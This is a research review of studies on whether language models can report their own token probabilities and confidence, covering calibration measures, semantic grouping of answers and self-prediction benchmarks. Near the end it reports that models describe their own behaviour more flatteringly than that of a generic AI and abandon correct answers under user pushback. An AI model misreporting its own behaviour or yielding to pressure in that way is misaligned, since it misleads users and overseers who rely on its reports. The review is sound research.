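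A likely explanation is that a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A model can put much of its probability on full sentences, which gives a short answer a low score however well the model would do on the question. The instruction removes most of those alternatives. Results on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where both prompts limited the reply to a letter, fit this explanation. Changing the prompt never changed which score had the better AUROC, and it shifted ECE by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, although the shift remained large for Qwen3.5-9B.

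Selection also played a part, because a model's answer is necessarily one that scored well under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang compared two answers from the same model to the same question, one generated with the original prompt and one with the short-guess instruction. Their scores differed by 0.008 on average in the bare context, but under the original prompt, the answer generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

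The context effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, which often ignored the requested format, and many of their answers were therefore excluded. The experiments cover short English answers given without prior reasoning, and the researchers judged correctness by string matching.

Kim and Kang also require that the confidence, token score and label in such comparisons all describe the same answer, and that the model itself gave that answer. Under the original prompt, scoring the dataset's reference answer instead cut the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273. It also raised the AUROC slightly, because the reference answer scored much higher when the model had answered correctly than when it hadn't. Breaking the rule could therefore make token probabilities look better than they are.

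Stated confidence also varied with wording. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, Kim and Kang placed different correct forms after "Guess:" and let the model supply the probability. The dataset's main form received 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative, which was also correct. The main form matched the model's own correct answers in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the alternative. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how natural the wording is to it. Correct answers also received only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers generated by other models.

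### Adding up the wordings

Scoring by meaning should reduce the effect of wording, and several researchers have tried to do it without drawing many samples. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, sort the vocabulary in advance into groups of tokens with similar vectors. At each step of generating an answer, they add up the probabilities of all the tokens in the chosen token's group, along with any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. "TV" thus counts towards "television", as does "tele" if the model goes on to write "television". They multiply these sums to get the confidence score.

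Across six open models and three sets of factual questions, grouping raised AUROC over the plain string probability in all 18 cases, by 0.011 to 0.057. The largest gain, from 0.770 to 0.827, was on Natural Questions with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the scores matched how often the answers were correct. Their method also groups alternatives only at the same step, so in the Paris example it could add "paris" to "Paris" but not the 24 per cent of replies that start with "The" and name Paris later.

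Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, groups complete phrases by meaning instead. In his example, a medical model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their probabilities add up to 0.60 both times. Phrases that fit none of the meanings go into a separate category, so that the calculation doesn't spread their probability over the rest.

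Dixon then treats 0.60 as a raw measurement and fits a correction against known probabilities. He compared his method with a model's printed confidence on the same 200 short market commentaries, each with four possible readings of investors' appetite for risk. Grouped phrase probabilities matched the reference reading in 88.5 per cent of cases, and printed probabilities matched it in 81.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points, so the advantage could be small. In separate tests on two small OpenAI models, paraphrasing the prompt rarely changed the result much, but putting the evidence before the definitions changed it considerably in roughly a fifth to a third of cases. Grouping therefore removed only some of the sensitivity to the prompt.

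How well the probability of a meaning predicts correctness depends on the model. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering school mathematics questions were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in far fewer than 100 per cent of the samples.

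Müller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for post-trained models. They collected 685,000 long answers from up to 20 models, and of the four methods they used on post-trained and reasoning models, only agreement across ten samples was well calibrated. The two studies use different questions and count agreement differently. Müller and colleagues also use a correlation between confidence and accuracy as one of their summary measures, and a consistently underconfident score could do well on it. Agreement can fail in any model that repeats the same mistake, since ten identical wrong answers look like certainty.

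Nakkiran and colleagues also offer evidence about whether a network could have access to the probability of a meaning. They argue that pretraining will calibrate a model on meanings if the network can work out, before its first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. To test this, they added a small set of trainable weights to base models of five sizes and trained those weights to produce the distribution of the model's own answers directly from the question. Models that learned this more easily tended to be better calibrated. The task was harder when the model normally reasoned first, because the added weights had to predict the outcome of reasoning that hadn't happened. The network may therefore have access to the probability of a meaning for short factual answers, but a model that can learn to predict its answers with extra training may not be able to describe them without it.

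### Matching the target to the question

In conversation, "How likely were you to say Paris?" is most naturally a question about meaning, so full sentences that name the city should usually count along with the single word. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of getting an answer that means Paris on asking again is 95 per cent. But the network can't directly access the temperature, so a model that answers 84 per cent has described its own distribution correctly. Marking that answer wrong would test whether the model knows the sampler's settings. To test only its knowledge of the distribution, a researcher should sample at *T* = 1, or put the settings in the prompt and tell the model to take them into account.

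A self-report about a particular token should be checked against that token's probability at the position where the model produced it. This comparison suits tests of whether a later position can recover an earlier prediction, because the stored states at the earlier position relate to the next token and don't necessarily contain a total over all possible sentences. The question must state that the exact wording matters, or a model that reports 84 per cent will look wrong for answering a different question.

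The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to limit replies to a few options that each take one token, such as the letters A to D, and to end the reply there. The first token, the string, its normalized form and the meaning then all have the same probability. However, the result applies only under that instruction. Kim and Kang's results are a reason not to assume that a model has the same distribution when it answers freely.

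The string probability is a poor target for longer replies, since even good ones are extremely improbable. A researcher who wants to know how predictable the typical token was can use the normalized score. To find out whether the model would reach the same conclusion again, the researcher should sample complete replies and group them by meaning. If the model reasons first, each sample has to include fresh reasoning, because resampling only the final answer after one fixed chain would produce the misleading 0.99 again.

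"How sure are you?" is a question about correctness, so the stated confidence should be checked against accuracy over many answers, using expected calibration error (ECE) for the numbers and AUROC for how well they rank the answers. A person deciding which answers to verify mainly needs a good ranking, while someone using the stated confidence to calculate the expected loss from an error needs the number to be right.

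Kim and Kang's alignment rule extends to probability self-reports. The self-report and the measurement should concern the same output, after the same preceding text and under the same settings. People usually ask for a self-report in a later message, when the conversation already contains the answer and the question about it. The measurement therefore has to use only the text before the answer, because a sample taken after the follow-up question comes from a different distribution.

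## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Researchers who compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities usually ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, not how likely it was to give that answer. The comparison is therefore only an indirect test of whether models can report their output probabilities. If a model drew on its token probabilities when stating its confidence, the two should be positively correlated across answers. Since 2023, several groups have tested for this correlation in models not specially trained for the task.

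### Three early studies

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They asked each model trivia questions, science questions and questions about common misconceptions, and had it give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. GPT-4's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on trivia and 0.201 on science, compared with 0.078 and 0.219 for what the researchers called its conditional probability. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut GPT-4's error on science to 0.056. Claude 1 was an exception, with an error on science of 0.265 for its stated probabilities and 0.216 for its conditional probability.

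Tian and colleagues estimated conditional probability from repeated samples because many closed models didn't return token probabilities. They drew ten replies to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same, and used the share of the most common answer, which can change only in steps of ten percentage points. They also sampled Claude at its default top-p of 0.7, which tends to raise agreement. Stated confidence in their study was often better calibrated than agreement among the ten replies.

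Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that agreement among a model's sampled answers predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did. They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions that included arithmetic, law and ethics. When they asked only for an answer and a confidence, the stated confidences were mostly between 80 and 100 per cent. The average AUROC of these confidences was 0.627 for GPT-4 and between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, for the other models.

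On GPT-3.5, they then had the model reason step by step and compared one stated confidence with the agreement among five samples. The average AUROC was 0.564 for stated confidence and 0.730 for agreement. On school mathematics problems, it was 0.548 for stated confidence and 0.927 for agreement. Asking for several guesses with probabilities gave an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement, but an AUROC of only 0.652. The different prompts also changed the model's answers, so these figures aren't based on the same set of answers.

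Xiong and colleagues had token probabilities only for GPT-3. With the prompt that asked for several guesses, the average AUROC over five question sets was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.62 for the probability of the tokens that gave the result. Neither is much use for finding errors. The calibration figures depended heavily on which probability score was used. On mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.08 for the probability of the whole string and 0.72 for its length-normalized version, although the two ranked the answers almost identically. GPT-3 got only 11.5 per cent of those problems right, so a score that is always close to zero looks well calibrated.

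In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. They had two open 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and two versions of GPT-3.5 answer Google search questions in a few words and add "certain" or "uncertain". They also assigned each answer one of these labels based on its average surprisal per token, using a cut-off chosen on a fifth of the questions. They then counted how often each label matched the correctness of the answer. For Llama 2, the stated label matched 45 per cent of the time and the token label 73 per cent. For ChatGPT, the figures were 53 and 67 per cent.

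The cut-off explains much of this advantage. Llama 2 answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly, so writing "uncertain" every time would have been right in 70 per cent of cases.

The same problem affects Ni and colleagues' finding that token probability has a bigger advantage over stated confidence on rarer questions. They asked for the parents of celebrities, then reversed the questions to ask for a child of each parent, a fact that training text is less likely to contain. The label based on ChatGPT's token probabilities matched whether its answers were correct more often than its stated confidence did, by 15 percentage points on the common questions and 20 on the rarer ones. But ChatGPT got only 13 per cent of the rarer questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched in 87 per cent of cases, and the token label matched in 88 per cent. On the common questions,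 the token label matched in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for the best constant label. The token probabilities therefore carried more useful information about the common questions.

These three results are less contradictory than they look, because stated confidence did well on calibration, agreement did well on ranking, and Ni and colleagues compared a tuned score with an untuned word. Kim and Kang also found that which signal is better can depend on the text placed before the answer, even when the answers are the same.

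### Comparing the numbers answer by answer

A study of self-report needs to compare a model's stated confidence and token probabilities with each other as well as with correctness. Researchers usually compare the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the answers by each number and measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

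Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, measured this correlation for six models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and riddles. Their token score was the probability of the chosen answer's letter, divided by the total probability of all the option letters. In a second prompt, they told the model that "a language model" had been asked the question, showed it the options and the chosen answer, and asked how certain it was of that answer. The model chose from six phrases ranging from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which they converted to numbers from 1 to 0.

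| Model | Correlation across the five question sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| InstructGPT-3 with human feedback | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

GPT-4's correlation is moderate, and the two small open models at the bottom show almost none, partly because they sometimes ignored the instructions and repeated the options or explained the answer without choosing a phrase. The prompt also affected the correlation for better models. For InstructGPT-3 with human feedback, replacing the full prompt with a numerical scale lowered the correlation on common-sense questions from 0.40 to 0.29 but raised it on a set of science questions from 0.26 to 0.37.

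Ni and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 to 0.37 on the Google questions and 0.13 to 0.38 on the questions about parents and children. The correlation can't reach 1 when the confidence score has only two values, because most answers are tied. Llama 2 wrote "uncertain" for 19 per cent of its answers, so its highest possible correlation, with tied ranks averaged, was about 0.68. Its actual correlation was 0.24.

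They then sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten equal groups and correlated the group averages. ChatGPT's correlation on the Google questions rose from 0.22 to 0.95, and Llama 2's from 0.24 to 0.75. ChatGPT was more likely to write "certain" in groups with higher token probabilities, but its stated confidence was a poor guide to the token probability of any single answer. However, the group correlation for the other version of GPT-3.5 was only 0.12 on the questions about parents.

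### Similar averages, different rankings

Two sets of numbers can have the same average and still disagree about nearly every answer. Suppose a model answers five questions as follows:

| Answer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Both columns average 0.85. The token probabilities put the answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the stated numbers put them in the order 4, 5, 2, 1, 3. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and their squares add up to 32. For *n* answers without ties, the formula is

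correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

which gives 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the model reports its probabilities perfectly, yet it is more confident in answer 5 than in answer 1.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that stated confidence and token probability had similar averages, but the correlation between them was weak or negative in most cases. Similarly, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little or no rank correlation between stated confidence and either token probability or entropy when Aya and Llama models translated from English into languages such as Czech, Hindi and Japanese. Token probability is a weaker guide to quality in translation because a sentence can have many acceptable translations.

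*Oops, Wait* (2026), by contrast, found strong positive correlations in reasoning models between self-reported confidence and a score built from token probabilities. The score adds the probabilities of tokens that tend to appear in correct reasoning and subtracts those of tokens that tend to appear in incorrect reasoning. Because it measures the reasoning rather than the probability of the final answer, the result doesn't contradict the weak correlations for answer probabilities.

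### Agreement among answers as a third measure

In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared all three signals in models that answer questions about images. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, on three sets of 500 or 550 questions. For the agreement score, they generated one answer at temperature 0 and counted how many of ten more answers, sampled at temperature 1, had the same meaning. Like Ni and colleagues, they converted every score to "certain" or "uncertain" and counted how often this label matched whether the answer was correct.

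The token score did better than the model's own label in all nine combinations of model and question set. On DeepSeek-VL2 with the hardest academic questions, for example, the label matched in 27 per cent of cases, the token score in 53 per cent and agreement in 60 per cent. Agreement did best in five of the nine combinations, but on Qwen2.5-VL it always did worse than the token score.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the fitted cut-off explained the token score's advantage, by having the models state a probability between 0 and 1 and fitting a cut-off to that number too. On LLaVA-1.5 with the academic questions, this raised the match rate from 25 to 61 per cent, compared with 68 for the token score. Across the nine combinations, the stated probability with a fitted cut-off never beat the token score, though it often came close. Much of the weakness of stated confidence in such tests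 therefore comes from where the cut-off for "certain" is set, which a researcher can correct afterwards.

Qwen2.5-VL was also overconfident more often when asked for its confidence after it had answered. When it gave its confidence together with its answer to a set of general-knowledge questions, 14 per cent of its replies were wrong but confident. When Ding and colleagues asked for the confidence in a second message, as a user does by asking "How sure were you?", the share rose to 67 per cent. They suggest that the model treats the answer already in the conversation as evidence of knowledge about the subject.

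### Recent models and missing probabilities

The problem persists in newer models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their logits in a single run separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

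*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could pick out the text that a teenager had written. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between its stated confidence and being right, and that correlation was 0.12, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The correlations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 were indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek V4's confidence hardly varied between answers, averaging 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5.2. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88, and a stated confidence was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. The study covers one narrow and difficult task, and it compares confidence with correctness, so it doesn't show how the stated numbers relate to token probabilities.

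Stated confidence is hard to compare directly with token probabilities in leading models because outsiders often can't get the probabilities. Tian and colleagues had to estimate them by sampling in 2023, and Obadinma and Zhu wrote in 2025 that many of the best models still gave no direct access to them. OpenAI and DeepSeek have been partial exceptions. The newest closed model in Kumar and colleagues' correlations is GPT-4, from 2023, and it is unclear how well those correlations apply to the assistants of 2026. Without log-probabilities, a researcher can still count how often a model repeats an answer, but the counts also depend on the provider's decoding settings.

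### Why the two numbers differ

One reason stated confidence and token probabilities differ is that they measure different things. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to choose where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. It chose "School" with a probability of 0.99 but rated its certainty at 0.20. Both numbers are sensible, because school is clearly the best option, but nothing in the question shows where any particular person met a friend. Stated confidence can also be the higher of the two. GPT-4 gave "teeth" a probability of 0.69 as the place where a cavity would be worrying, yet was "very certain" of it. Xiong and colleagues point to the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it, but the claim is false.

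A model's stated confidence may also reflect what it will do with the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated a confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Calibrated log-probabilities predicted abstention only to the extent that they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence was more closely related to the later choice than to correctness. After examining the part of stated confidence that was not shared with the log-probabilities, the researchers concluded that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. They found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

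Rounding is another cause. Xiong and colleagues found that stated numbers were typically multiples of five, and suggested that models copy the way people talk about confidence. If a model writes "90" for answers with token probabilities of 0.55, 0.8 and 0.99, the differences between those probabilities can't show up in a correlation.

The probabilities of the digits retain some of the detail lost in the printed number. Suppose a model writes "90" for two questions, but the first digit had a probability of 0.99 of being "9" in one case and 0.6 in the other, with "8" as the only alternative. Averaging 90 and 80 by these probabilities gives 89.9 and 86. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calculates a confidence score this way. In one test, keeping accuracy at 98 per cent or more required discarding 28.1 per cent of the examples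 when using this score and 39.7 per cent when using the printed numbers. The score uses the probabilities of the stated confidence, not of the answer, so this improvement doesn't show that the model can report how likely its answer was.

The stated confidence is also a single sample from the model's distribution over digits or phrases. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated certainty varied more between runs at higher temperatures. This random variation weakens any correlation between stated confidence and a fixed token probability.

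Post-training affects stated confidence and token probabilities differently. Tian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, generally worsened the calibration of the log-probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They argue that this training favours putting probability on the preferred answer, whereas pretraining favours matching how often each answer occurs. Stated confidence can be less affected because the model produces it as separate text. The effect of post-training on the correlation between the two is less clear. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of about zero for GPT-3 and higher correlations for OpenAI's later models, and they suggest that human feedback may have helped. Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

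Ni and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a model has no access to the distribution of its answer when it states its confidence. The architecture does allow some access, because at later positions the model can read nearly finished versions of the prediction. But models may not use that access in practice.

### What a correlation can show

A positive correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show that a model consulted its own probabilities, because question difficulty alone can produce one. Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, with token probabilities above 0.9 on every easy one and below 0.7 on every hard one. If it states 95 per cent for every question that looks easy and 70 per cent for every question that looks hard, the rank correlation over all 100 answers is 0.87, even though the stated numbers contain no information about the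 differences within either group. A person who had never seen the model's probabilities could assign the same two numbers by reading the questions.

Kumar and colleagues' prompt makes this explanation especially plausible because it presented the answer as some language model's. GPT-4 could respond well by judging how convincing the answer was, as it might for an answer from anyone. Ni and colleagues' grouped averages also fit the explanation, since broad differences in difficulty would produce a strong trend across ten groups and a weak match on single answers. But averaging also cancels random variation, so a faint signal from the model's own probabilities would produce the same pattern.

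Weak correlations are just as hard to interpret. A model that could report its token probabilities exactly might still state a different number when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Rounding, a narrow range of stated numbers or a poorly chosen token score could also weaken the correlation. Even a consistently negative correlation implies that the stated number carries some information about the token probability, since an observer could reverse the order to predict it. A weak correlation does show that users can't treat the stated number as a substitute for the token probability.

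One way to reduce the effect of difficulty is to compare only questions the model finds about equally hard, such as those it answers correctly in a similar share of samples. In the example of 100 questions, the correlation would then fall from 0.87 to zero. Questions without a right answer, such as the one about a favourite season, remove the effect of difficulty, but anyone can still guess that "summer" is a more popular reply than "winter". Another control is to give a second model the same question and answer and check whether its estimate follows the first model's token probabilities equally well.

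## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model can guess from general knowledge that it is more likely to name "summer" than "winter" as its favourite season, and any other model could guess the same about it. Researchers control for this with a second model. They can ask both models to predict the first one's output and see whether the first does better. They can also question only the first model and compare its answers with the measured probabilities of both. If the answers fit the second model's probabilities as well as the first's, they contain nothing specific to the first model.

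The control is only as good as the match between the models. Two models that differ in size and training data also differ in general knowledge and in their probabilities, so each one's answers will tend to fit its own probabilities better, even if neither can report on anything internal. Researchers can apply the same control to claims about temperature. For example, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model's correct inference of its own temperature is a minimal example of introspection.

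### Prompted answers and measured probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families without any extra training. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. OLMo was especially useful because its developers had released several versions of the same model that differed only in the random seed used in training.

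The first experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair, Song and colleagues computed two numbers:

measured preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P(answer choosing sentence 1) − log P(answer choosing sentence 2)

To measure the prompted preference, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and had it answer 1 or 2. They asked again with the sentences swapped and averaged the results, in case the model favoured one position. Three of the eight wordings asked what the model itself would produce, so part of the test had the model report directly on its own probabilities.

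They then calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. In this invented example, models A and B are closely related, and positive numbers indicate a preference for sentence 1. The last two columns show two sets of answers that A might give.

| Sentence pair | A, measured | B, measured | A, prompted (case 1) | A, prompted (case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
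| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with A, measured | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with B, measured | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In case 1, A's answers have a correlation of 0.6 with its own probabilities, but they fit B's equally well, so they are not evidence of self-knowledge. In case 2, A's answers fit its own probabilities much better than B's. If the researchers had compared A only with an unrelated model whose preferences did not correlate with A's answers, case 1 would also have looked like self-knowledge.

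For pairs of models A and B drawn from 21 models, Song and colleagues used a regression to predict how well A's answers matched B's probabilities, based on how similar the two models' probabilities were. A model would have a self-advantage if its answers matched its own probabilities better than the regression predicted.

They found no such advantage. They started with 1,048 sentence pairs and concentrated on the 294 where at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own measured preferences was never above 0.25. More similar models fit each other's answers better, but after allowing for similarity, unrelated models scored 0.05 higher than models paired with themselves. A model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, the extreme end of the scale, where a straight line can easily overshoot, so this gap doesn't mean that models are worse at describing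 themselves than at describing others.

The OLMo copies avoid this problem because comparing them doesn't require a fitted trend. A model's answers correlated about as strongly with its own probabilities as with those of its OLMo relatives. Across six sets of items, the difference in correlation (own minus relatives') ranged from −0.011 to 0.008, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The correlations themselves were between 0.14 and 0.40.

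In the second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. One item ended with Van Gogh proposing either "marriage" or "fielder". The test used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items mattered most, because they have no right answer that would make all the models agree. The models showed no self-advantage on any of the four sets.

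The models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance under both methods, so failure to understand the questions can't fully explain these results. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when prompted than when judged by the probabilities they gave the sentences. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair of sentences. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is partly separate from the knowledge it uses to generate language.

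### Training a model to forecast its own answers

The main positive result comes from models that had extra training on the task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their continuation of a sentence, whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without first reasoning in writing, and the researchers checked the replies by running the actual prompts at temperature 0.

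Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model by training it further on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of prompt it hadn't seen in fine-tuning rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether a model predicts itself better than another model can by fine-tuning a second model on the first model's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't be explained by one model being more capable. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving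 after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues' calibration test is the closest to a probability self-report. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. When asked repeatedly for the second character of its answer, a calibrated model should reply "a" 70 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues compared the two distributions by sampling each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. Training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained on another model's behaviour only reached 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not its probability. However, the models expressed probabilities through how often they gave each reply, not as stated numbers. Llama's improvement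 was also smaller for other properties.

In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. They didn't train it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the network would first compute that it would continue with "Fuji", then extract the "u" in its later layers. Both steps have to fit into a single pass, so the network is short of layers, as in any other two-step problem. Simulation in a single pass would also explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long reply, the name of a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review they would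 write. The models were also no better than other models at predicting when they themselves would give in to a user's hint. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

Song and colleagues object that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. Both models may have learned the same method, which is to work out what they would write and then report a property of it. This method gives Llama's answers when Llama uses it and GPT-4o's when GPT-4o uses it, so Llama would beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama, but a model very similar to Llama might do just as well. The evidence that self-predictions followed the changed behaviour fits this method well and is harder to explain by stored facts.

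Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but argue that introspection also requires the model to represent its own processing as such, not just carry it out and read off the result. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain size. The rule could be perfectly reliable without monitoring anything in this sense. Their objection matters for claims about introspection, but it matters less for someone who only needs accurate probabilities.

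### Forecasts without extra training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark for models that haven't had such training. In one task, a model reads a creative-writing prompt and must immediately name the *k*th word of the answer it would give at temperature 0. Across ten models, the rate of exact matches ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The difficulty depends heavily on *k*, because for *k* = 1 the model only has to give the word it would have started with anyway. The main text gives the range of *k* as 1 to 10, but the appendix gives 1 to 3.

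In another task, the model reads an ethical dilemma with two options and must predict, without reasoning, the probabilities it will assign to them after thinking step by step. The researchers average those later probabilities over ten runs. For comparison, they also ask the model for its immediate probabilities, without mentioning future reasoning.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error of each forecast and immediate answer. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model gives two options 80 and 20 per cent after reasoning, a forecast of 70 and 30 has a divergence of about 0.04 bits, and an immediate answer of 50 and 50 has one of about 0.28 bits. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the probabilities given after reasoning than the immediate answers were. The ten models scored between 54 and 70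 per cent on this task in the benchmark.

The target in this task is the final probabilities that the model writes after reasoning, as the prompt requires. The test therefore compares two self-reports, and neither is necessarily close to how often the model would choose each option.

The forecasting prompt may also help the model think better about the dilemma, without telling it anything about itself. Naphade and colleagues found a sign of this in Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention more widely over the text when forecasting than when answering immediately. Copying the wider pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. They suggest that the wider pattern allows a more careful analysis of the dilemma, which would improve the forecast even if the choice were someone else's.

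Models in the benchmark generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if models had no advantage in predicting themselves. But the researchers didn't choose similar models for the comparison, and the ten models come from six developers, so general differences between models could produce the same result.

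### Self-descriptions compared with descriptions of AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of behaviour across many prompts, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They used nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each evaluation had different conditions, such as school subjects, and they measured how well a model's predicted rates correlated with its actual rates across those conditions.

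Each model's self-description was compared with three alternatives: answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general", other models' descriptions of themselves, and the other models' measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
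| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

When models were given the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. The word "you" made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description reported rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

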